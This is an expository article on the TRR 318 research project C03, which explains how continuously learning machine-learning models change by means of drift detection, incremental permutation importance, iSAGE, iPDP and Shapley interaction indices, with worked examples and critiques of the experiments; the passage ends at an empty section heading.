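# Explaining change in machine learning models: the work of Project C03 in TRR 318 Constructing Explainability

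## What is Project C03, and how does it explain that a model has changed?

Project C03, "Interpretable machine learning: Explaining change", is a German research project on machine learning models that keep changing after deployment. A bank's credit model, for example, may learn from new loans every day, and the people who rely on it need to know when and how its decisions have changed.

C03 belongs to TRR 318 "Constructing Explainability", a research centre at Paderborn University and Bielefeld University. More than 60 researchers from seven disciplines study there how to make artificial intelligence understandable to its users. The German Research Foundation (DFG) has funded the centre since July 2021. It approved about 14 million euros for a second period, according to Paderborn University's *Major success for Paderborn and Bielefeld research into social artificial intelligence*.

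Barbara Hammer of Bielefeld University and Eyke Hüllermeier of LMU Munich lead C03. DFG's *Interpretable machine learning* record lists Paderborn University as the formal applicant. TRR 318's *Project C03* page lists Fabian Fumagalli, from Hammer's group, and Maximilian Muschalik, from Hüllermeier's, as the main researchers. The first period ran from July 2021 to December 2025. According to Paderborn University's *TRR 318* project page, its aims were to change models infrequently without giving up accuracy, and to explain and justify each change to the user. Besides the method described below, the group produced explanations that update with every observation (iPFI, iSAGE and iPDP), algorithms for Shapley interactions, and the software library shapiq.

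The second period runs from January 2026 to June 2029. Paderborn University's *TRR 318-2* page for C03 announces a move from post-hoc to "ex-ante" methods, and from homogeneous models to "compound AI-systems". The page defines neither term, so the explanations here follow ordinary usage. Post-hoc methods, as in LMU Munich's *Interpretable Machine Learning* course, examine a model after training. An ex-ante method would make explanation part of the design, for instance by restricting the learner to models that people can read. A compound AI system combines several components, such as a language model, a search engine and a program that checks the answers. Its behaviour can change when engineers replace just one component.

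### Streams, drift and feature importance

A data stream is a sequence of observations that arrive one after another and cannot be stored in full, such as the readings of a factory's sensors. Incremental learning means updating a model with each new observation instead of retraining it on a full dataset. A Hoeffding tree, for example, is a decision tree that grows a new branch only once enough observations have arrived in one region to justify the split.

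The distribution that generates the data may change over time, which researchers call concept drift. The probability of seeing features x together with an outcome y is P(x) · P(y | x), and either factor can change. Virtual drift changes only P(x), as when a bank receives more applications from young people but an applicant of a given age and income is as likely to repay as before. Real drift changes P(y | x), as when the same applicant becomes less likely to repay after interest rates rise. Real drift usually matters more because it makes the old decision rule wrong.

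To describe what a model relies on, C03 began with permutation feature importance (PFI), the rise in a model's error when one feature's values are shuffled across the data. For a model h and N observations, the PFI of feature j is

PFI(j) = (1/N) · Σ ( ‖h(x̃ᵢ) − yᵢ‖ − ‖h(xᵢ) − yᵢ‖ ),

where xᵢ is an observation, yᵢ its true outcome, and x̃ᵢ the same observation with a value of feature j from another, randomly chosen one. If a credit model errs on 10% of applicants, and on 25% after someone shuffles the incomes, income has a PFI of 0.15. The measure is model-agnostic: it needs only the model's predictions, not its internal structure.

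### Explaining the difference

Hammer and Hüllermeier proposed explaining the change in a model directly, in a paper published in Schulte, Hoffmann and Mikut (2021), *Proceedings. 31. Workshop Computational Intelligence*. Rerunning PFI after each change would leave the user to compare successive lists of importances. They assumed that the user already knows an earlier model, the reference. The user is told how the current model differs from the reference, and the current model then becomes the new reference. They proposed this partly because people tend to prefer stability and so need a good explanation before they will accept a change to a familiar model.

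*Agnostic Explanation of Model Change based on Feature Importance* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2022) organised the task around four questions. The first is how to represent a change. A change to a decision tree can be shown as the newly added branch, if that branch is small. A neural network's weights are hard to interpret, so a list of features that gained or lost importance is more useful than the updated weights. The second question is how to quantify a change, so that large changes can be distinguished from small ones. The third is how to compute it efficiently, since the data keep arriving and some explanation methods are slow even on a fixed dataset. The fourth is when to tell the user about it. Frequent explanations track the model closely but may overwhelm the user or describe noise that the next update will reverse, while infrequent ones may miss an important intermediate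 step.

Quantifying a change requires a distinction between two kinds of it. Syntactic change alters how a model is written down, and semantic change alters the function from inputs to predictions. A decision tree can reorganise all its branches and still give every applicant the same answer as before, which is a large syntactic change and no semantic change at all. Hammer and Hüllermeier measured semantic change by the expected discrepancy between the old model h and the new model h′:

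Δ(h, h′) = ∫ ‖h′(x) − h(x)‖ p(x) dx.

For a classifier with classes 0 and 1, this is the probability that the two models disagree on a randomly drawn case. Nobody knows the true density p(x), especially during drift, so the integral has to be estimated. The 2021 paper suggested drawing test points uniformly from the feature space, while Muschalik and colleagues averaged over observations from the stream.

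The 2021 paper also included the question of how to give the user convincing reasons why the change was needed, which is not among the four questions from 2022. Hammer and Hüllermeier had suggested showing people cases that the old model got wrong and the new one classifies correctly. The omission matters because justifying a change was one of C03's stated aims, and a list of shifted importances does not by itself show that the shift was an improvement.

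### The method, step by step

The procedure of Muschalik and colleagues works with any incremental classifier:

1. The classifier learns from the first K observations. The method keeps a copy of the resulting model as the reference, together with those observations and the PFI of each feature.
2. A drift detector called ADWIN monitors the classifier's accuracy. It keeps a window of recent results, whose length it adjusts, and compares older with newer stretches. It raises an alarm when their averages differ by more than chance would plausibly produce.
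3. After an alarm, the method collects the next K observations while the classifier goes on learning. It ignores any further alarms in the meantime.
4. It estimates the expected discrepancy between the reference and the current model over both stored sets of observations, and compares the result with a threshold τ (tau).
5. If the discrepancy exceeds τ, the method computes the current PFI of each feature, subtracts the reference value, and shows the user the size of the change and the differences. The current model, data and PFI values replace the old reference. Otherwise the user sees nothing and the reference stays as it was.

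The design runs ADWIN first because it needs only predictions the classifier has already made, whereas the discrepancy and the PFI require stored data and extra runs of the models. Two settings, τ and ADWIN's confidence parameter δ, control how often the system notifies the user. A higher δ leads to more alarms.

The reference stays the same when an alarm is rejected, so small changes can add up. A model that has changed a little at each of several alarms is still compared with the last version the user knows, and the total change may eventually cross the threshold.

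### The STAGGER experiment

Muschalik and colleagues tested the method on STAGGER, an artificial data stream, because they could calculate the size of the change in it. Each object in the stream has a size, a colour and a shape, each with three possible values, which makes 27 combinations. At first, an object belonged to class 1 if it was small and red, which holds for 3 of the 27. Around observation 1,250 of 2,000, the rule switched, and class 1 then contained all medium and large objects, 18 of the 27. No object satisfies both rules, so they disagree on 3/27 + 18/27 = 0.778 of all cases. Two models that had each learned one of the rules perfectly would show the same discrepancy.

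The researchers ran the experiment 100 times for each of three classifiers: an adaptive random forest (an ensemble of decision trees), a nearest-neighbour method with a managed memory, and a perceptron (a simple linear model). They set K to 300, δ to 0.025 and τ to 0.3. ADWIN reliably detected the drift, with some delay. The averages were as follows.

| Classifier | Discrepancy | PFI of size, before → after | PFI of colour, before → after |
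|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.775 | 0.146 → 0.441 | 0.148 → 0.000 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.775 | 0.149 → 0.439 | 0.148 → 0.000 |
| Perceptron | 0.776 | 0.146 → 0.445 | 0.150 → 0.000 |

Shape, which neither rule uses, stayed at zero throughout. A calculation confirms that the importances are also about right. Under the first rule, a shuffled colour causes an error only if the object is small (probability 1/3) and exactly one of the true and shuffled colours is red (probability 4/9). The probability of an error is therefore 4/27, or 0.148, and the same holds for size. Under the second rule, a shuffled size causes an error whenever exactly one of the true and shuffled sizes is small, which has probability 4/9, or 0.444.

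The random forest's user would thus learn that size had gained about 0.295 in importance and colour had lost 0.148. The user would surely also want to know that small objects, which used to be the only candidates for class 1, are now excluded from it, but PFI doesn't show this. It measures how much a model depends on a feature, not the direction of the dependence. If the rule switched from "small" to "medium or large", every prediction would flip and the discrepancy would be 1, yet the PFI of size would be 4/9 before and after. The user would see a large change with no feature to account for it.

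ADWIN sometimes raised an alarm in the STAGGER runs when there was no drift. A classifier's accuracy can dip temporarily by chance, even if the function it has learned stays the same. In such cases the old and the new model still agreed on most observations, so the discrepancy stayed below 0.3 and the method did not report a change. This is good evidence that the second test works, although the conditions were favourable. The researchers knew that the real change would measure about 0.78, and the threshold of 0.3 was well below that. Someone running a live system doesn't have such a figure, and Muschalik and colleagues concede that it remains unclear how users should choose these settings.

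### A harder test, and the Shapley value

A second experiment, which gave less clear results, used a generator of artificial loan applications with nine features. The rule for granting a loan depended first on age and salary, and later on age and education. The experiment used 20,000 observations and 50 runs for each classifier, and left out the perceptron because it could not learn rules of this kind. The random forest reached an accuracy of 0.868, compared with 0.971 on STAGGER. The discrepancy averaged 0.469, much closer to the threshold, which was now 0.4.

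The explanation correctly reflected the main change. In the random forest, the PFI of salary fell from 0.256 to 0.034 and that of education rose from 0.012 to 0.316. The importance of age also rose, from 0.167 to 0.301, although both rules included age. Commission was in neither rule, but its PFI fell from 0.096 to 0.024, evidently because the forest had used it as a partial substitute for salary. In this generator, commission is zero on one side of a salary of 75,000 and random on the other. Muschalik and colleagues advise caution with changes in PFI unless the model is sufficiently accurate.

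The commission problem is a general weakness of PFI. The measure hides one feature while leaving all the others in place, as Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, in *Explaining Change in Models and Data with Global Feature Importance and Effects*, point out. If two features carry the same information, the model can fall back on one when it loses the other, and both may look less important than they are. The usual remedy comes from game theory. The Shapley value divides a total among players by averaging what each adds to every possible group of the others. With n players, and v(S) for the amount that a group S achieves together, player i receives

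φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over all groups S that do not contain i. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when the players arrive in random order.

In machine learning, the players are usually features, and v may be, for example, the reduction in a model's error. If income alone lowers the error by 10 points, age alone by 4, and both together by 20, then income adds 10 when it comes first and 16 when it comes after age. Its Shapley value is the average, 13. Age adds 4 or 10, so its value is 7, and the two values sum to the full 20. Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of groups doubles with every additional feature, and this is the reason for much of C03's later work.

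### Changes that leave accuracy intact

Another limitation is that the method can miss changes that leave accuracy about the same. It computes the discrepancy only after ADWIN has reacted to the accuracy, so the threshold τ can reject a false alarm but can't correct a missed one. Consider a credit model that is wrong about 20% of applicants, all of them old. After some months of updates, it is wrong about a different 20%, all of them young. Its accuracy is 80% at both times, and if it stayed near that level in between, there was no change in accuracy for ADWIN to detect. Yet the two versions disagree on 40% of applicants, which is more than the threshold in the STAGGER experiment, and many users would want this change explained.

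Muschalik and colleagues argue that because an incremental learner is optimised for performance, a substantial change in the model will most likely coincide with a change in performance. This is plausible for sudden real drift, which both experiments contained, but less convincing for slow drift or for a model that replaces one informative feature with another. They acknowledge that ADWIN does not directly measure semantic change, and that their discrepancy estimate needs a fixed block of data, during whose collection the method cannot detect new changes.

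Two other approaches from Hammer's group have different starting points. Judging by their funding, neither is part of C03. Both papers credit German federal ministries, and the first also credits the Volkswagen Foundation, but neither credits TRR 318.

In *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations*, Artelt, Hinder and colleagues (2021) compared the old and new models case by case. They used counterfactuals, which state the smallest change to an input that would alter the prediction. If a rejected applicant needed a higher income under the old model and needs a longer employment history under the new one, the reasons for rejection have changed even though the decision has not. The comparison can therefore reveal changes that do not show up in accuracy or in a count of disagreements. In one test, the researchers trained a model on house prices in areas with low nitric oxide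 pollution and then refitted it on all areas. As expected, the two models' counterfactuals differed almost only in the pollution feature. Such explanations are local, so somebody must choose which cases to compare. The paper offers a way to rank cases by how much the two models' counterfactuals differ.

In *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023) explained drift in the data rather than change in the predictive model. In the simplest version, they trained a new classifier to tell whether an observation comes from before or after the drift, then applied standard explanation methods to that classifier. In a stream of animal photographs where grey foxes replaced red ones, the resulting counterfactuals changed mainly the colour of the fur. In a simulated water network, importance scores from C03's iPFI identified the faulty pressure sensors, with some delay.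 Because these explanations describe the data, they also cover virtual drift, including drift to which the deployed model never responds. But they cannot show a loan officer whether the bank's model now treats applicants differently.

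## How can an explanation keep up with a model that learns continuously?

The 2022 method explains a change only after the model's accuracy has set off an alarm and another block of data has arrived. C03's next three methods, iPFI, iSAGE and iPDP, need no alarm. They update the explanation with every observation, as an incremental learner updates the model. In 2024, Muschalik and colleagues showed that all three follow one rule, which they named incremental MAGE (for "model-agnostic global explanation"):

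φₜ = (1 − α) · φₜ₋₁ + α · λₜ.

Here φₜ is the explanation at time t, λₜ is a term calculated from the newest observation and the current model, and α is the smoothing parameter, between 0 and 1. The methods differ mainly in how they calculate λₜ. A stream is too long to store, so the current model can't be rerun on all earlier data after each update. A window of the latest 2,000 observations would fit in memory but would still require thousands of predictions at every step.

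The smoothed explanation lags behind the model. A term from k observations ago has the weight α(1 − α)ᵏ, and everything older than the latest k observations has a combined weight of (1 − α)ᵏ. By the standard conversion α = 2/(N + 1), a value of 0.001 corresponds to a window of about 2,000 observations. Suppose the importance of income in a credit model drops suddenly from 0.30 to 0.10. After 1,000 more observations, 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ or about 37% of the weight is still on data from before the drop, so the explanation would show an importance of about 0.17. That weight takes about 3,000 observations to fall to 5%. With α = 0.01 it takes about 300, but a single unusual observation then moves the explanation ten times as far.

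### iPFI: importance from one observation at a time

Ordinary PFI shuffles a feature's values across the whole dataset, which is impossible when some of the values have yet to arrive. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental permutation feature importance (iPFI)*, take the replacement value from an earlier observation instead. For feature j, the term is

λₜ(j) = ‖hₜ(x̃ₜ) − yₜ‖ − ‖hₜ(xₜ) − yₜ‖,

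where hₜ is the current model and x̃ₜ is the newest observation with the borrowed value of feature j. This takes two predictions. A single term is very noisy, since most replacements either change nothing or turn a correct answer into an error, and the smoothing averages the noise out.

The borrowed values come from a reservoir, a small store of L earlier observations. Fumagalli and colleagues compared two ways of filling it. In uniform sampling, every earlier observation is equally likely to be in the store, so new ones enter less often as the stream grows. In geometric sampling, each new observation replaces a randomly chosen stored one. The chance of drawing the observation from r steps ago is p(1 − p)ʳ⁻¹, with p = 1/L. If the reservoir holds 100 observations, the latest has a 1% chance of being drawn, and the one from 500 steps ago has less than a 0.01% chance.

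The researchers first tested iPFI on models that no longer changed. They presented five datasets as streams, each in ten random orders, and compared the results with ordinary PFI. After scaling the importances to between 0 and 1, they added up the absolute differences over all features. The median sum ranged from 0.010 on artificial loan applications to 0.132 on a bank's marketing calls. The bank data have 16 features, so even the largest median is less than 0.01 per feature on average. The two kinds of sampling did about equally well, as expected for data in random order.

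Geometric and uniform sampling gave different results on elec2, a stream of 45,312 records from the New South Wales electricity market, in which the task is to predict whether the price will rise or fall. In *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)*, an earlier version of the paper, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2022) swapped the values of the most important feature with those of another after 20,000 observations. They then measured the error against PFI recalculated at intervals. After the swap, the median error stayed at 0.037 with geometric sampling but rose from 0.041 to 0.353 with uniform sampling. The uniform reservoir still held many values from before the swap, so the model received combinations of values that no longer occurred in the stream. When only the rule for granting loans changed in the artificial data, and the features kept their distributions, the errors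 were nearly the same (0.024 and 0.022).

In the same experiments, the error depended heavily on α. In one loan stream, the rule changed after 15,000 of 20,000 observations. With geometric sampling and α = 0.001, the median error was 0.061 before the change and 0.246 after it. With α = 0.01, it was 0.128 before and 0.077 after. The lower α adapts more slowly and is better while the rule is stable, but the higher one is better just after a drift, and the user has to choose before knowing which situation will arise. Fumagalli and colleagues recommend setting α separately for each task. On elec2, varying the reservoir size between 50 and 2,000 observations made little difference.

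elec2 also contains a drift of its own. For roughly the first 20,000 observations, the feature vicprice (presumably the price in neighbouring Victoria) is always zero. Real values then appear, and the model begins to rely on them. Fumagalli and colleagues found that the importances shifted while the model's performance showed no visible change. The 2022 method can miss a change of this kind.

### iSAGE: dividing the reduction in loss

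Like PFI, iPFI can underrate features that carry the same information. The measure SAGE (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) avoids this by using the Shapley value to divide a model's reduction in loss among its features. *iSAGE* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) makes SAGE incremental.

For each new observation, iSAGE puts the features in a random order. It starts with all of them hidden and uses the model's average prediction so far. It then reveals the features one by one and records how much the loss falls at each step. To predict with some features still hidden, it fills them in with m sampled sets of values and averages the m predictions. The term for feature i is

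λₜ(i) = loss before revealing i − loss after revealing i.

Suppose the average prediction gives a loss of 0.69 for one applicant. Revealing income lowers the loss to 0.50, then revealing the postcode raises it to 0.55, and revealing age lowers it to 0.20. The terms are 0.19, −0.05 and 0.35, which add up to 0.49, the difference in loss between guessing the average and using the model. Another applicant would get the features in another order, and over many orders the average of each feature's terms approaches its Shapley value. Unlike PFI values, the terms always add up to the full difference in loss, so a user can read a feature's importance as its share of the model's improvement over the average prediction.

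Testing iSAGE under drift requires true values for comparison, but calculating them for a model that changes with every observation would take far too much computation. Muschalik and colleagues therefore trained six random forests on six different loan rules, froze them and calculated their SAGE values in advance. They then built streams that switched at random between the rules, and changed the forest at each switch. They compared iSAGE with SAGE recalculated on a sliding window. With a switch about every 2,000 observations and a window of 500, iSAGE had a mean squared error of 0.034, compared with 0.248 for the sliding window with the same amount of computation. With a switch about every 10,000 observations, the errors were 0.015 for iSAGE and 0.061 for the sliding window.

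The paper has a small discrepancy. For the sliding window that uses 20 times as many predictions, the main text gives an error of 0.283, while the appendix gives 0.248. The figures for this version and the one with fewer predictions seem to be swapped in one of the tables. The conclusion holds either way, since both errors are at least seven times iSAGE's. Even the best window size in the appendix, 100 observations, left an error of about 0.15.

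Extra computation helped so little because, after a switch, the window still contains observations that follow the old rule. The new model gets many of these wrong, so features that it uses correctly appear to harm its predictions. iSAGE's older terms are also out of date, but each was computed from a model and an observation that followed the same rule. The test somewhat favours iSAGE because the forests were fully trained from the moment they appeared. A real learner would pass through many intermediate states, for which the experiment has no true values.

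The researchers also simulated a water network with 29 pressure sensors, two of which developed faults at different times. They trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, on the readings as they arrived. iSAGE divided the reconstruction error among the sensors, and the faulty one stood out clearly each time. This single simulation with two faults illustrates the method but does not show how often it would flag a healthy sensor.

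### Two ways to hide a feature

The sampled values that stand in for hidden features can come from two distributions. Interventional removal draws them independently of the visible features, using the same geometric reservoir as iPFI. Observational removal draws them conditionally on the visible features, so that the completed observation looks realistic. For a group S of visible features, the two versions of the restricted model are

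interventional: E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

observational: E[ f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S ].

The second is harder to estimate in a stream. iSAGE trains one Hoeffding tree per feature to predict that feature from the others, and keeps a small geometric reservoir at every leaf. To fill in a hidden feature, it follows the tree down to a leaf and draws a value from the reservoir there. If a split depends on another hidden feature, it picks a branch at random, with probability proportional to the number of earlier observations that took that branch. It draws each hidden feature's value separately, so a correlation between two hidden features can still be lost.

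In the artificial loan data, the choice between interventional and observational removal changes how important commission appears. Commission is zero above a salary of 75,000 and random below it, so a random forest uses it as a partial substitute for salary, although the loan rule includes only age and salary. If commission is hidden for an applicant who earns 120,000, interventional removal may fill in 40,000, which is impossible at that salary. Some of the forest's trees then treat the applicant as a low earner, the loss rises, and commission receives substantial importance. Observational removal fills in zero, the value for people with such a salary, so the loss stays the same and commission receives almost no importance.

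*On Feature Removal for Explainability in Dynamic Environments*, a 2023 conference paper by Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, compared the two approaches in a more extreme case. The data stream had four features, and the outcome depended only on whether the first was positive. All four were perfectly correlated for the first 10,000 observations and independent afterwards. During the first phase, the model, a Hoeffding tree, happened to split on the second feature. Interventional iSAGE gave that feature a high importance, while observational iSAGE gave all four similar values. After the drift, the tree had to switch to the first feature, and both versions showed this change.

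The paper concludes, borrowing from Chen and colleagues, that interventional removal is "true to the model" and observational removal is "true to the data". The first claim fits the experiment well. The second is more doubtful if it means, as the paper suggests, that observational removal reveals what causes the outcome. Before the drift, the observational values did not single out the one feature that mattered, and no method could have done so with perfectly correlated data. Interventional removal seems the better default for explaining changes in a model. It showed that the tree relied on a substitute for the feature that mattered, which is a useful warning because the model will fail once the correlation breaks. Muschalik and colleagues leave the choice to the user.

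### iPDP: curves instead of scores

A partial dependence plot shows the direction of a feature's effect, which an importance score does not. It sets the feature to a series of values for all observations and plots the model's average prediction at each value. In *iPDP*, Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2023) replaced the average over a dataset with a moving average. For each new observation, the method computes the model's predictions as the feature takes each value on a grid, then adds the resulting curve to the running one with weight α.

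The grid also has to move as the data change. If salaries in a stream shift from 20,000–80,000 to 60,000–160,000, a fixed grid would cover a range where few applicants remain. iPDP therefore spreads its test points evenly over the feature's recent range, or between its 5% and 95% quantiles to exclude extreme values. It then smooths the points' positions in the plot with the same rule it uses for the predictions. With α = 0.001, the right-hand end of the salary curve would move from 80,000 to about 131,000 after 1,000 observations.

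Averaging both coordinates works if the effect is roughly a straight line over the distance that a grid point travels, because the average of points on a line also lies on the line. If the effect is curved, the average can be misleading. For example, if the prediction is 1 at −1 and at +1 but 0 in between, averaging the two outer points gives a point at 0 with a prediction of 1, so the plot would temporarily show a high prediction where the model gives a low one.

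Muschalik and colleagues showed the benefit on a stream they named hyperplane, in which a weighted sum of two features determines the class. After 20,000 observations, they changed the first feature's weight from 1 to −0.5 and its mean from 100 to 200, and made the opposite changes to the second. A Hoeffding tree learned from the stream throughout. The iPFI scores changed, so a user would have known that something had happened. But only the iPDP curve showed that higher values of the first feature now made class 1 less likely instead of more likely, and that the feature's values had moved to a new range.

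On elec2, the researchers used the curves to decide when to inform the user. They reduced the vicprice curve to a single number, its deviation from its own average, and had ADWIN monitor this number instead of the accuracy. Three of the resulting alarms show how the model's use of the feature changed. At first, while vicprice was always zero, it had no effect on the prediction. It then had a U-shaped effect and later, over a wider range, a more linear one. Unlike the 2022 method, this approach does not depend on accuracy, but it too can miss changes. A rising curve and its mirror image deviate equally from their averages, so ADWIN could detect a complete reversal only while the moving average passes through a flat stage in between.

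### What the guarantees cover

All three methods come with mathematical guarantees, but most of these assume a fixed model and stable data, whereas the methods are meant for change. For iPFI, Fumagalli and colleagues proved that with a fixed model the expected estimate falls short of the true importance φ by

(1 − α)^(t − t₀ + 1) · φ,

where t₀ is the time of the first estimate. The shortfall arises because the estimate starts at zero, and it soon disappears. The variance is of the order −α log α under uniform sampling and α + p under geometric sampling. A smaller α therefore gives a steadier estimate, but with geometric sampling some noise may remain however small α is, unless the reservoir is large.

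For a changing model, the expected error is at most δ + δ_S, plus a remainder that shrinks with time. Here δ is the largest expected discrepancy between the current model and any earlier one, and δ_S is the same quantity with the feature replaced. This bound is uninformative after a large change. In the STAGGER experiment, the old and new rules disagreed on 0.778 of all cases, while the largest importance was about 0.44, so the bound would allow an error greater than any of the importances. An intermediate step in the proof gives a more informative bound, a weighted average of the differences between past and present importances, with weights that fade as in the income example. Even this bound assumes that all observations come from one distribution, so it applies to a model that is still learning but not to concept drift.

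The iSAGE paper states that an analysis under drift would need strong assumptions, and its theorems cover only the static case. Under one theorem, with α = 1/t, deviations between iSAGE and ordinary SAGE larger than ε become rare as t grows. But ε has to exceed (1 − α)^(t − t₀ + 1), which for this α approaches 1/e, or 0.37. That is larger than the importances themselves in the paper's test on Californian house prices, which only reached about 0.3. The test is better evidence that iSAGE approximates SAGE, since the two matched on average, although iSAGE varied more between runs.

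iPDP has one result that does allow for change. Muschalik and colleagues proved that the expected curve is a weighted sum of the model's past partial dependence values, with the highest weights on the most recent. This establishes what the method averages, but not how close the average is to the current model's curve. For that, they again assume a fixed model and stable data, along with an effect that is locally linear.

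So the case for using these methods under drift rests on the experiments. The results are encouraging, but the experiments rely heavily on artificial data streams and the elec2 dataset, and the drifts are mostly sudden ones that the researchers introduced themselves.

### Cost and practical use

Each method takes little computation compared with recalculating an explanation from scratch, but not compared with training. When Fumagalli and colleagues timed iPFI on an adaptive random forest, it added 73% to the training time on a stream with 3 features. With 72 features, the explanation took 7.7 times as long as the training. Almost all of this time went on the model's predictions, so speeding up the other steps would hardly help. iSAGE needs up to m predictions per feature, or up to 290 per observation in the water network, where m was 10. Muschalik and colleagues acknowledge that approximating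 Shapley values still takes a lot of computation, and that iSAGE does not separate out the interactions between features. Fine-grained curves for every feature may be infeasible in some applications, according to the iPDP paper.

None of these papers tested the explanations on people. The 2022 version of the iPFI paper describes experiments with human users as "paramount", the iSAGE paper calls for rigorously evaluating how people interact with such explanations, and the 2024 paper still lists human-centred presentation as future work. Constantly changing scores raise questions that static ones don't. For example, an operator who sees a feature's importance fall from 0.30 to 0.25 over an afternoon can't easily tell whether the model is changing, the estimate is fluctuating, or the smoothed score is still adjusting to something that happened that morning.

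The group published its code as iXAI, a Python package that works with the stream-learning library River. PyPI's *ixai* page describes the package as a "first iteration" and lists only PFI and SAGE, while the project's GitHub page places the iPDP code in the same package. According to a third-party listing, Good First Issue's *mmschlk/iXAI* entry, the code was last changed in December 2024.

Adoption elsewhere appears modest. *Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking* (2025), a study of models for communication networks, calls the results of incremental explanation methods promising but their adoption "still limited". It instead uses the established methods SHAP, which is also based on the Shapley value, and mean decrease in impurity, which adds up how much each feature's splits improve a decision tree. Mean decrease in impurity needs no extra predictions because the tree already stores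 the necessary statistics. Fumagalli and colleagues had found that it ranked the features in the same order as iPFI on both elec2 and the loan data. This weakens the case for using iPFI on a tree or forest, since iPFI's main advantage is that it also works with every other kind of model.

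## How can the joint effects of features be measured and computed?

PFI, SAGE and partial dependence plots describe features one at a time, and so do C03's incremental versions of them. Describing features separately can hide how a model combines them. Suppose one credit model gives an applicant half a point for a steady job and half a point for a high income. Another model gives no points for either alone and one point for both together. An applicant with a steady job and a high income gets one point from either model.

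A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds over all the orders in which the features can be added. Each feature has a Shapley value of 0.5 in both models. In the second model, the feature added last adds the whole point, and each feature is last in half of the orders. An incremental learner could therefore switch from the first model to the second without changing this applicant's Shapley values.

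The models differ in the interaction between the two features:

v(both) − v(job) − v(income) + v(neither).

This is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0 for the first model and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the second. Each Shapley value already includes half of the joint effect, so an explanation that lists the interaction separately has to subtract that half. For the second model, this order-2 decomposition gives main effects of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and an interaction of 1, which matches the model's rule. The first model keeps its main effects of 0.5 and has no interaction. In the earlier example, with Shapley values of 13 for income and 7 for age, the interaction is 6, so the main effects are 10 for income and 4 for age.

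Interactions can also be negative. If either feature alone yields the full point and adding the other changes nothing, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The features are redundant, yet their Shapley values are again 0.5 each.

### Three ways to extend the Shapley value

With more than two features, the interaction within a group S can depend on which other features are visible. The discrete derivative measures it in the presence of one particular group T of the others:

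Δ_S(T) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · v(T ∪ L),

where the sum runs over all subsets L of S. For a pair, this is the four-term formula above with T visible throughout. The Shapley interaction index (SII), which Grabisch and Roubens introduced in 1999, averages it over every T that contains no member of S:

I(S) = Σ ( |T|! · (n − |S| − |T|)! / (n − |S| + 1)! ) · Δ_S(T).

If S is a single feature, I(S) is its Shapley value. The index satisfies three axioms that carry over from the Shapley value: linearity (the scores for a sum of games are the sums of the scores), symmetry (interchangeable features score the same) and dummy (a feature that never matters scores zero). A fourth, the recursive axiom, makes the index unique. Under this axiom, the interaction of a pair equals the Shapley value of the two features merged into one player, minus the Shapley value of each feature when the other is absent.

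SII lacks the Shapley value's efficiency, so its scores do not add up to the model's output. Three other indices restore efficiency for groups of up to k features. k-SII keeps the SII scores of the largest groups and corrects those of the smaller ones, as the halving did above. Its correction weights are the only ones that achieve efficiency. Shapley-Taylor drops the recursive axiom and adds one on how to distribute interactions, which assigns the effects of groups larger than k to the groups of exactly k features. Faith-Shap instead requires faithfulness, meaning that the scores must give the best approximation of v over all groups under a weighted least-squares criterion.

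The three agree if no effect involves more than k features. Otherwise they can differ considerably. Suppose that a model with four features gives a point only when all four are present, and that the explanation stops at pairs:

| Index | Each feature (4) | Each pair (6) |
|---|---|---|
| k-SII | −0.25 | 0.333 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.167 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.20 | 0.300 |

Each row adds up to 1, but a user could reasonably ask whether a single feature counts against the applicant. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) calls the definition of a unique index "an open research question". This is a serious objection to presenting any one set of interaction scores as the explanation of a model.

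### How interactions relate to PDP, PFI and SAGE

One reply is that the right score depends on its purpose. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, developed this view with a tool from statistics. Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) writes a model as a constant plus the effects of single features, pairs and larger groups:

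f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

The effect of a group of features is the average prediction with those features held fixed, minus the constant and the effects of all smaller groups within it. For a single observation, this effect equals the group's discrete derivative with no other features held fixed.

Explanation methods differ in how much of a feature's interactions they include in its score. A pure effect leaves them out, a partial effect includes a share of each, and a full effect includes all of them. The Shapley value is a partial effect that splits each interaction equally among the features involved. For the credit models, each feature would score as follows.

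| Model | Pure | Partial (Shapley) | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a point for each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A point only for both | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A point for either | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

In this scheme, a partial dependence plot shows pure effects on the prediction, SAGE measures partial effects on the loss, and PFI measures full effects on the loss. The last row shows why PFI underrates features that carry the same information, and the middle row shows that PFI also counts a joint effect once for every feature involved.

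The differences also appear in real models. Fumagalli and colleagues analysed how much each feature contributed to the variation in a model's predictions of Californian house prices. Median income had almost no pure effect but a strong full effect, because it mattered mainly in combination with latitude and longitude. In another test, a language model rated the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative pure effect and a positive Shapley value, because it reversed the effect of "bad".

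The paper gives four questions for choosing a method. Is the explanation about one case or the whole model? Is it about single features, the total influence of a group, or an interaction? How far should it reflect the distribution of the features? And how far should higher-order interactions enter the score? These questions help to choose between PFI and SAGE, but not among k-SII, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, which are all partial effects with different weights. The axioms partly help with that choice. For example, Faith-Shap suits a user who wants to predict the model's output when some features are missing, while Shapley-Taylor keeps the scores of single features free of interactions. The objection is therefore partly right, and anyone who publishes interaction scores should name the index.

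### Approximations for any model

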